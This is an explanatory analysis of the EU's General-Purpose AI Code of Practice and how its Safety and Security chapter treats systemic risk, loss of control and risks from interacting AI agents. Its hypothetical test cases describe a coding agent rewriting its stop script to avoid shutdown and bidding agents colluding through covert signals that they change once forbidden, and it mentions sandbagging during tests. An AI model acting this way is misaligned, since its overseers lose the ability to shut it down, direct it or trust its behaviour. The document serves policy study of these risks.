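# The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and Risks from Interacting AI Agents

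## What is the Code of Practice, and what does its Safety and Security chapter require?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A company that follows the Code can cite this to show that it complies with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

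Two of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, are for every developer of a general-purpose model. The third, Safety and Security, is for the few companies with the most advanced models and deals with systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm large enough to affect the whole EU. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations outside Europe too.

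The Safety and Security chapter covers each AI model separately. But companies increasingly sell models as AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and one person's agent has to interact with other people's agents. Some risks arise only from these interactions. Whether the EU could regulate those risks sooner through the Code than by amending the AI Act depends on what each text already requires. This section starts with the Act.

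### Models, systems and who answers for them

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, roughly as one might distinguish an engine from a car. Under the wording in force, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can be built into a variety of downstream systems (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, shows the text with the July 2026 changes marked). An AI system is what people use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool that sorts insurance claims.

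The Act assigns legal duties according to this split. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it and wherever it is based. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. A company that trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it is the provider of both. A travel firm that builds a booking assistant on another company's model is the provider of the assistant but not of the model, and a hotel that uses the assistant at its front desk is a deployer. A family that uses it to plan a holiday is neither, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use.

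In this vocabulary, an AI agent is a system consisting of a model plus instructions, tools and permissions. A single model can be used in thousands of agents built by people its developer has never met. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in the recitals of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But they add that an assessment of the model should also cover the software into which others may build it, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee that software.

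### The legal minimum

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the safety duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

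A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider capability as well as computation, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which adjusts details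 of a law unless Parliament or the Council vetoes it. The amending regulation of July 2026 did not change the threshold.

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which excludes dangers that moderately capable models pose equally. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the many products that depend on it. A risk that comes from the sheer number of ordinary agents fits the third condition rather well but the first only awkwardly.

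Providers of models in this class owe four things under Article 55(1), on top of the paperwork that every general-purpose model requires:

- They evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may stem from the model's development, its sale or its use.
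- They track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, without undue delay.
- They keep the model and the physical infrastructure around it adequately secure against cyberattack.

That is nearly the whole text. The Act does not define a good evaluation, say how much risk is too much, or specify how many days count as "undue delay", so the Code was written to provide these details.

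### What an agent ecosystem is

An agent ecosystem is a population of AI agents, from several providers and users, that interact with one another and with shared services. For example, one could form if fog closed an airport one evening and stranded a few hundred passengers, most of whom had a phone assistant that could search, book and pay. Nobody would have designed this ecosystem or be in charge of it. The assistants would come from different companies, but they would all turn to the same airline booking systems and the same hotels, whose own agents would set room prices minute by minute.

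Interacting agents can go wrong through miscoordination, where they have compatible goals but still fail to reach them. Suppose each passenger's assistant reserves seats on four different flights to be safe. The morning flights all show as full, and passengers sleep on the floor even though there were enough seats for everyone. In conflict, the agents' goals clash. Two assistants try to book the last room in town, and one floods the hotel with requests so that the other cannot get through. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete. Competing hotels' pricing agents settle into never undercutting each other, and rates triple without any manager having agreed to it.

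A tester who examined one of these assistants alone might find nothing wrong with it, because it did what its owner wanted. The term "agent-ecosystem risk" therefore refers to a risk that arises from the interaction of many agents, or from a failure they share, and that may not be visible in any one of them. The definition includes shared failures because, if half the assistants at the airport run on the same model, a flaw in that model affects all of them at once. The Code lists collusion, conflict and "mis-coordination" among the tendencies that a provider should consider when it looks for the sources of risk in its model.

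### Who has signed, and what a signature does

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations.

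Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories. Meta had announced its refusal before the first signatures became public, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) noted on 1 August 2025. Euronews counted some 26 companies among the first to sign. The list has since become shorter, and the Commission gives no reason for the difference. The number of signatories does not show how many companies the safety chapter affects in practice, because several of the smaller ones may have no model with systemic risk.

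By signing the Code, a provider signals its intent to adhere to it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Until a harmonised standard is published, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act then allow the provider to rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its legal duties. A harmonised standard is a technical norm from the European standards bodies. It gives companies that follow it a stronger benefit than the Code does, called a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming these companies comply with the duties the standard covers.

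The Code carries no such presumption, according to Recital 41 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending act of July 2026, which describes the legal effect of codes as "limited". The chapter's objectives also state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory can therefore keep every commitment and still be found to have broken Article 55. It would have a good starting position in arguing otherwise, since the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool.

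Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties as those that do. Those that follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. If Meta has a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it has the same four duties as OpenAI but must build its own case that it complies. According to the Commission, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

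There is a small untidiness in the wording. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still speak of an "approved" code, while the July 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to approve one by implementing act and so give it general validity across the Union. Recital 41 bridges the gap by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (For providers with systemic risk the recital cites Article 54(2), evidently a slip for Article 55(2).)

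All this was fairly theoretical for the Code's first year. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### From the framework to the first tests

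The chapter consists of ten commitments, which Samwald and colleagues break down into more detailed measures. For example, suppose a signatory is training a model larger than any it has sold before and can see that the training run will pass 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission, and the notification starts a deadline.

Commitment 1 requires the company to have a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. The company must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after the notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Framework sets out which levels of risk the company will accept and what safeguards each level would require. For each risk that it grades in tiers, the company also estimates in the Framework when it will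 have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. These estimates can be ranges or probability distributions, as long as the company states its assumptions.

The Framework also sets trigger points for quicker tests, for instance when training passes a certain amount of computation or when more people get access, so assessment begins long before launch. The company reviews the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think that events have undermined it. Each review includes a check on whether the company has done what it promised.

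Commitment 2 requires the company to identify systemic risks. The company lists what could go wrong with its model, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and works out which of these risks are systemic. It must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It then writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

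Commitment 3 requires the company to analyse every risk it has identified. The company must gather information that does not depend on the model, such as literature reviews and databases of past incidents, model how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a range in euros of damage, but it may also be a verbal grade such as "moderate", so the AI Office cannot easily compare estimates from different companies.

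The main part of the analysis is testing the model, and the requirements for it are quite demanding. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the company has to draw out the model's full abilities at least as well as the attackers in its scenarios could, using the tools and surrounding software that the model will have in real use. It must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (performing below its ability during a test). The testers need relevant qualifications, enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safety measures in place. They also need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because companies release models every few months.

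### Outside evaluators and the "similarly safe" exemption

For each systemic risk, the signatory must supplement its own staff's tests with work by independent external evaluators, meaning people or organisations with no financial or managerial dependence on it. It must give them adequate access and time. This requirement has two exceptions. Under one, a signatory may proceed without external evaluators if it searches early and properly for qualified ones, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then treat the lack of external evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

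The other exception is likely to matter more. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have passed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, which is presumed if the company built it. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

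The new model must then meet three conditions when compared with the reference model. First, the company must foresee no materially different scenario for harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks (quick standardised tests), apart from a negligible margin of error. Third, there must be no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped.

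The exemption sensibly spares a company from testing a cheaper, weaker version of a model it has already examined. Frontier releases should seldom qualify when compared with a model from before July 2025, because their scores will be higher. It is less clear whether they would qualify when compared with the company's own previous release, since the chapter lets the company disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that bring no material increase in risk. The text also leaves open whether a model that skipped external evaluation under the exemption can become the reference for its successor. If it can, a series of small increases in capability could add up to a significant one without any external evaluation. The exemption also removes other duties, including giving external evaluators access after release and, where it holds for every identified risk, updating the company's report to the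 AI Office every six months.

### The decision, the safeguards and the Model Report

After analysing the risks, the company uses the criteria in its own Framework to decide whether they are acceptable, as Commitment 4 requires. For the four mandatory risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company adds a safety margin for anything it may have missed, such as abilities its tests failed to reveal or safeguards that someone might bypass. It may proceed with development, sale or use only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards, and repeats the risk identification and analysis.

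The Code gives companies the most discretion in deciding how much risk is acceptable. It sets no limit, in deaths, euros or probability, above which a model may not be sold. Each signatory sets its own limit, explains its choice, and applies the limit to its own models. The AI Office can challenge the explanation. One defence of this approach is that nobody knew in 2025 where the limits belonged, but it means two companies could reach opposite decisions on equally dangerous models and both be following the Code.

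Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, the measures that keep a model from doing harm when people use it. These must withstand deliberate attempts to break them. The chapter gives examples but doesn't require any particular one. A company might filter training data, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, train it to refuse certain requests, or expand access gradually. Another example is techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents".

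Commitment 6 requires companies to protect their models from theft. Each company defines a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The company has to include foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack. An appendix lists the protections, including encryption of the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), a register of every device that holds a copy, and sandboxes to stop the model from copying itself out. A company may replace a listed measure with another that provides the same protection. The commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one that anybody can already download.

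Commitment 7 requires a Safety and Security Model Report, which sets out the model's systemic risks and the company's case for accepting them. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which that case would no longer hold. It must also include the results of the company's evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that readers can judge what a score means. The company must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why there were none. It must also describe how it intends the model to behave and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

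The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may provide the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with the main justification without delay. The company does not have to wait for permission at any point in this procedure. The Code requires disclosure, while the power to restrict a model's access to the market comes from the Act.

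After launch, a company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially weakened, for example because the model has gained new tools or customers have begun to build it into different kinds of systems. For its most capable models, it must also deliver an update every six months, unless nothing has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the "similarly safe" exemption applies.

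Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company is responsible for managing systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues distinguish four responsibilities. The first is overseeing risk management, which typically falls to a committee of the board. The second is owning the risks, which should fall to an executive who runs the part of the business that creates them, such as the head of research. A third person supports and monitors that work and must not be in charge of research or products. Finally, an audit function assures the board that the arrangements are adequate. A signatory that follows this pattern in full is presumed to have met the measure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) devotes most of its analysis to this division of responsibilities, on the ground that it needs more clarification than the rest of the commitment. The commitment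 also covers money, staff and computing power for the people with these responsibilities, and a "healthy risk culture", which includes not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

### After release

Once the model is on the market, the signatory monitors it to find out whether the original decision still holds. This post-market monitoring is part of the risk analysis under Commitment 3. The signatory can choose from many methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and privacy-preserving logs of the model's inputs and outputs. If the signatory runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model inside those products. The chapter has no equivalent requirement for products that other companies build, although the signatory will hear about some of them through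 the other methods.

The company also gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may also read the model's reasoning if it writes this out before answering. The company promises not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they behave responsibly. It may delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless an exceptional reason requires longer. These promises are among the most valuable in the chapter for independent researchers but, again, they don't apply to models that count as similarly safe.

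The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the chapter sets deadlines in days. These run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved. The signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
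| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or their escape by the model's own action | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The second row goes beyond the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which doesn't list cybersecurity breaches separately. The initial report covers when the incident happened, who was harmed, which model was involved, what chain of events led to it and what the company is doing about it. An update is due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with an analysis of the root cause is due within 60 days of the resolution. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

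These deadlines are tight, but they depend on the company noticing the incident. When its model runs inside somebody else's product, the company may first learn of an incident from a newspaper article, so the chapter requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media and incident databases. They must also tell downstream firms and users about any direct reporting channels.

Commitment 10 requires the company to keep a detailed description of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after launch, along with an account, as far as it knows, of how the model fits into AI systems. The AI Office can ask for these documents at any time. The company publishes a summary of the Framework and of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and leaves out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

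## How does the Code classify systemic risks, and what counts as loss of control?

Under Commitment 2, a company must identify systemic risks using the classification in Appendix 1 of the Safety and Security chapter. The appendix covers broad types of risk, the characteristics that make a risk systemic, sources of systemic risk, and four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess. It has no separate entry for risks from interacting agents. The Code covers them only if they fit the definition of a specified risk, most plausibly loss of control, or if a company identifies them itself and they qualify as systemic.

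### Types, sources and the four specified risks

The five types of risk are the areas of harm named in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, from public health to society as a whole. The Code adds examples that companies must draw on, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, threats to economic security or democratic processes, and concentration of power.

The part on sources of risk lists what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and the conditions in which people release and use it. A company that identifies one of these sources, such as a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, still has to work out what harm could follow and whether that harm would be systemic.

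The four specified risks have short definitions:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making it much easier for someone without training to design or obtain them.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automating the search for software flaws and the writing of code that exploits them.
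- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers in high-stakes positions.

Three of these definitions use the word "enabling", so they mainly concern what people could do with a model's help. Loss of control is the only one about the people in charge of a model becoming unable to control it.

While the Code was still in draft, Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, objected in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that the compulsory list would exclude smaller developers and researchers. It wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of predicting the technology years ahead, and it considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four listed risks.

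### Two ways into the assessment

Every assessment must cover the specified risks. A company may conclude that its model poses little risk of harmful manipulation, for example, but only after analysing that risk.

The company must identify any other systemic risks through a structured process, starting with its own list of what could go wrong. To compile the list, it must consider what it knows about similar models, past incidents and near misses, as well as relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the AI Office published a warning about collusion between shopping agents, for example, every signatory would have to take it into account. Each company would still make the initial decision on whether the risk was systemic.

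After identification, the steps are nearly the same for specified risks and for any additional risks a company identifies. One difference is that the Code requires capability tiers only for specified risks, so a company can use other criteria for an additional risk if tiers don't suit it. That flexibility could help with agent ecosystems, where the danger may depend more on how many agents are in use than on what any one of them can do.

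The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, four months before the final text, required a weaker search for additional risks. It listed "other types of risks for potential consideration" separately, and a company had to select one of these only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique from a digital rights organisation, argued that this discouraged companies from looking at discrimination and privacy at all. The final Code partly addresses this complaint by requiring every signatory to work through all five types of risk and describe in its Model Report how it did so, but it keeps the condition about high-impact capabilities.

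### The definition of loss of control

The definition covers losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model, so losing any one of these abilities is enough. Because the definition includes the word "reliably", a model that ignored one stop command in fifty would arguably meet it even though the model usually obeyed.

The Code then lists where such risks may come from:

- misalignment with human intent or values
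- self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it
- self-replication and self-improvement
- deception
- resistance to goal modification
- power-seeking behaviour
- autonomously creating or improving other AI models or systems

The text states only that the risks "may emerge" from these causes, so a company could hardly dismiss a plausible route to loss of control just because it isn't listed.

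The European Commission's third draft, from March, was broader and vaguer. It spoke of an "inability to oversee and control" autonomous models that might result in large-scale threats or other systemic risks, and listed technical failures, deliberate modification and attempts to bypass safeguards as possible causes. The final text drops the clause about consequences, adds power-seeking to the causes, and replaces the general language about oversight with the three abilities. This makes it easier to test a model against the definition, but loses the emphasis on oversight, which matters for agent ecosystems. A person who can switch off an agent but doesn't know what thousands of them are doing together has lost oversight, yet the final definition depends on whether they can still switch it off.

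People use the term "loss of control" much more widely than this. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe concerns ranging from a model rapidly copying itself out of its developer's computers to "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence bit by bit. In *All Governances Papers*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research notes that the term appears in the Code, a Californian law, a US Senate bill and some AI companies' policies, but argues that policymakers lack a shared understanding of it that they could act on.

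### Three test cases

**A model that resists shutdown.** An engineer leaves a coding agent tidying up a spreadsheet overnight and sends it a stop command in the morning. The agent has rewritten the script that would have carried out the command, and keeps working. The definition clearly covers this case, because a human has lost the ability to shut down a model and the likely causes, such as misalignment or resistance to goal modification, are on the list. The task was minor, which would affect the company's estimate of severity but not whether the definition applies.

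AI agents could together cause an outcome nobody can stop, even if each one follows its owner's instructions. Suppose 200,000 customers of one bank have each told an AI assistant to move their savings elsewhere if the bank starts to look unsafe. A false rumour spreads, and a few assistants move their owners' money. The withdrawals make the bank look less safe, so more assistants do the same, and the bank runs out of cash in twenty minutes. Every assistant did what its owner had asked, and any owner could have switched theirs off.

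The definition of loss of control, at least on its ordinary meaning, doesn't cover the bank run. Humans lost control of the run, but they could still direct, modify and shut down every model involved. The same would be true if all the assistants ran on one model. The Code's glossary requires a provider to consider together all the versions of its model that contribute to a risk, but the provider would still control them all and could switch them off at once.

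The definition could arguably be read more widely, because the chapter's recitals call for "purposive interpretation", meaning that readers should interpret the commitments in light of their aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. This argument is weak for the bank run, because the definition refers to a model and nobody had lost control of one. It is stronger if shutdown is technically possible but would do too much harm. If half a country's payments went through agents built on one model, switching the model off might cause a disaster of its own, and one could reasonably doubt that anyone still had the ability to "reliably" shut it down. This case is closer to gradual disempowerment, and the text doesn't settle whether it counts as loss of control.

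AI agents might coordinate against their instructions. In a hypothetical case, several building firms use agents to bid for public contracts, and each firm has told its agent not to share information with competitors. The agents begin to signal to each other through the last digits of their bids and take turns winning. When one firm notices and forbids this, its agent switches to a different signal.

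The definition covers this case because the agent's disobedience means the firm can no longer reliably direct the model behind it. Misalignment with human intent and deception are both listed causes. Coordination between the agents would not be enough by itself. If the firms had never mentioned competitors and their agents had drifted into high bids, each agent would be following its instructions, as in the bank run.

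Even where the definition applies, it covers only one model at a time. An agent might break its instructions only when it interacts with other agents that respond to its signals, so a provider that tests its model alone may see nothing unusual. If the bidding agents run on models from three providers, each provider has to assess loss of control for its own model, but the definition doesn't require any of them to assess the group.

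### How a definition becomes a threshold

A company has to turn this definition into measurable tiers. The Code doesn't supply any, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework that companies are free to copy. The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which draws mainly on the final Code, divides loss of control into two tiers.

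One tier is about AI research. A model reaches it if it can complete, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. METR's reason is that such a model could start a cycle in which AI improves AI faster than anyone can supervise. Before using the model internally, the company would need a documented argument that the model will not sabotage the company or trigger an unsafe acceleration. A governance board and an outside organisation would have to approve that argument.

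The other tier, sabotage, covers models that could undermine the processes that keep the company's AI safe, for example by weakening security so they can copy themselves outside the company, secretly making their successors misaligned, or keeping unauthorised copies running on the company's computers. METR gives no number for this tier, suggesting only that these abilities roughly require high reliability on long projects. The safeguards include automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning, narrow permissions for agents, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

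An earlier version, written for the March draft, had a tier for "deceptive alignment" instead of sabotage. METR set the limit there at a model with enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control undetected, even while people monitored its outputs. The later version lists particular outcomes instead, which should be easier to test for.

These tiers are illustrations, and companies can choose others. But the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so a company whose model passed the eight-hour mark would need to add a higher one. When METR revised the framework in November 2025, it added that it did not believe the framework was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

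Both of METR's tiers describe what a single model can do, mostly inside the company that built it, and neither depends on how many agents there are in the outside world. A company could apply them perfectly and learn nothing about the bank run, which it could include in its assessment only as an additional systemic risk.

### Can an agent-ecosystem risk count as systemic?

The Code lists three "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65) of the Act, and six "contributing" ones.

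The bank run easily meets two of the essential characteristics. It would have a significant impact on the Union market, since it could harm society as a whole, and the Code includes economic security among its examples. (The March draft named "financial system stability", which fitted even better.) It could also spread at scale across the value chain. Dozens of firms might sell savings assistants built on the same few models, and if a model tended to react to rumours, so would every product that used it.

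The remaining essential characteristic is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. Most agent-ecosystem risks will have difficulty meeting this criterion. For example, a fairly simple program can move money in response to a warning signal, and 200,000 of them could empty a bank. If less capable agents can cause the same harm, it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced models.

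The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting favour a strict reading. In the statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call this condition the core component of the definition. They also asked the Commission to announce that it would interpret the duties as applying only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

CDT argued against this reading in March 2025, objecting that each risk would have to pass its own test even after the model had passed the Act's threshold. It noted that, under the Act, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and that the largest models amplify familiar harms because so many products depend on them. CDT was concerned with discrimination and privacy, but its argument also fits agent ecosystems fairly well, since the risk from a flaw shared by a million agents comes from its reach.

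However, the Act's wording supports the chairs' position. Article 3(65) names reach as one way a risk can have a significant impact, but keeps the condition about capabilities as a separate requirement. The final Code likewise lists capabilities under the essential characteristics and reach only under the contributing ones.

Another of CDT's arguments may be more useful. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it, so a familiar harm can grow with capability. A company or regulator could look for the same kind of link in an agent ecosystem. Suppose the savings assistants read the news, predict what other assistants will do, try to withdraw money before them, and open accounts at other banks without help. The run then depends on long-term planning and autonomous operation, both on the Code's list of capabilities. The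 risk can qualify as systemic if only the most advanced models do these things well enough, but probably not if it comes simply from the number of assistants.

Timing makes this harder because the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models of the day, so the standard keeps rising while an ecosystem takes time to form. By the time millions of people have a capable savings assistant, the newest models will be better still, and cheap ones may be good enough to start a bank run. The risk could stop being specific to the frontier just as it became serious. One of the Code's recitals partly addresses this by invoking the precautionary principle and stating that companies should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. A company that did this properly would consider the future ecosystem while the capability was still new.

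The contributing characteristics are much kinder to agent-ecosystem risks:

| Contributing characteristic | The bank run |
|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges at the frontier | Depends on the mechanism |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes, because more assistants mean more withdrawals |
| Can materialise faster than people can respond | Yes, within twenty minutes |
| Can trigger other risks or chain reactions | Yes, if customers of other banks take fright |
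| Is difficult or impossible to reverse | Partly, since some transfers might be recoverable but confidence would be slow to return |
| Lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm | Yes, one rumour is enough |

The Code doesn't specify how many of these characteristics a risk needs, or whether they can make up for a missing essential one. The word "essential" suggests that they can't. The March draft had a separate measure that already excluded any additional risk that wasn't specific to high-impact capabilities, but it put six characteristics in a single list, as if a company could weigh specificity to advanced capabilities against speed or cascading effects. The final version made the ranking explicit.

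A company might also object that the bank run stems from customers' instructions and the way banks work, not from its model. This objection is weaker, because the Code's list of sources of systemic risk includes interactions with other AI systems and the number of people who use the model.

The drafters kept the compulsory list short because, they said, other parts of the AI Act or other EU laws dealt better with some serious risks. CDT replied that these laws leave large gaps. An AI system built on a model with systemic risk falls outside the Act's rules for systems if it is neither high-risk nor subject to transparency duties. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A bank's savings assistant with 200,000 users could easily fall outside both sets of rules, although banking supervisors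 would have their own powers over the bank.

The European Commission's third draft of the Code said that additional measures might become necessary for certain models used in agentic AI systems, but the final chapter has no such set of measures. The draft's preamble also stated that the absence of a specific commitment does not absolve providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The final chapter's recitals omit that sentence, but Article 55 of the Act imposes the duty. A provider must therefore address a risk from interacting agents if it meets the legal definition of systemic risk, whether or not the Code mentions it.

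## Which provisions of the Code reach AI agents and their interactions?

The Safety and Security chapter mentions ecosystems of AI agents and collusion or conflict between AI models, but only in lists. A company must consider some of these items and may ignore others. The chapter's compulsory parts deal with one model at a time, but they require a company to test its model as an agent if people are likely to use it as one, and sometimes to test several agents together.

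### How strong each duty is

The strength of a duty depends on a few recurring words. Where the Code uses "will" for something signatories do, the duty is compulsory, although the word "appropriate" often leaves room for judgement. Where a signatory must take something "into account", it has to consider the point but may conclude that it doesn't matter for its model. Anything after "such as" or "e.g." is an example that the signatory can replace. Recitals impose no duties but guide how to read the rest.

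| Provision | What it means for agents | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | Open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties | Compulsory |
| Appendix 3.2 | Tests that match the model's expected use and the skill of likely attackers | Compulsory |
| Appendix 3.3 | Tests of whether safeguards work | Compulsory, in proportion to how much the company relies on them |
| Measure 3.5, point (3) | Monitoring the model inside the company's own agents | Compulsory |
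| Measure 5.1 | Safeguards against systemic risks | Compulsory, but the company chooses which |
| Measure 7.3(1)(b) | Stating assumptions about how the model will fit into AI systems | Compulsory |
| Measure 7.6 | Updating the Model Report after new tools or integrations | Compulsory if they materially undermine the safety case |
| Measure 10.1(2) | Describing how the model fits into AI systems | Compulsory, as far as the company knows |
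| Appendix 1.3.1, items (5)–(11), (13), (14) | Autonomy, planning, tool use, evading oversight and similar capabilities | To be considered |
| Appendix 1.3.2, items (9), (10) | Collusion, mis-coordination and conflict with other AI | To be considered |
| Appendix 1.3.3, items (1), (2), (4), (8), (10), (12) | Access to tools, scale, human oversight, number of users, surroundings, interactions with other AI | To be considered |
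| Measure 3.5, list of methods | Analysing usage logs, searching public forums | To be considered |
| Measure 3.2, list of methods | Simulations | Example |
| Measure 5.1(7) | Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents | Example |
| Recital (b) | Assessing the model together with the software around it | Guides interpretation |

### The sources of risk in Appendix 1.3

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 "potential" sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (behavioral tendencies), and 13 affordances and other factors, which concern the model's setup and surroundings.

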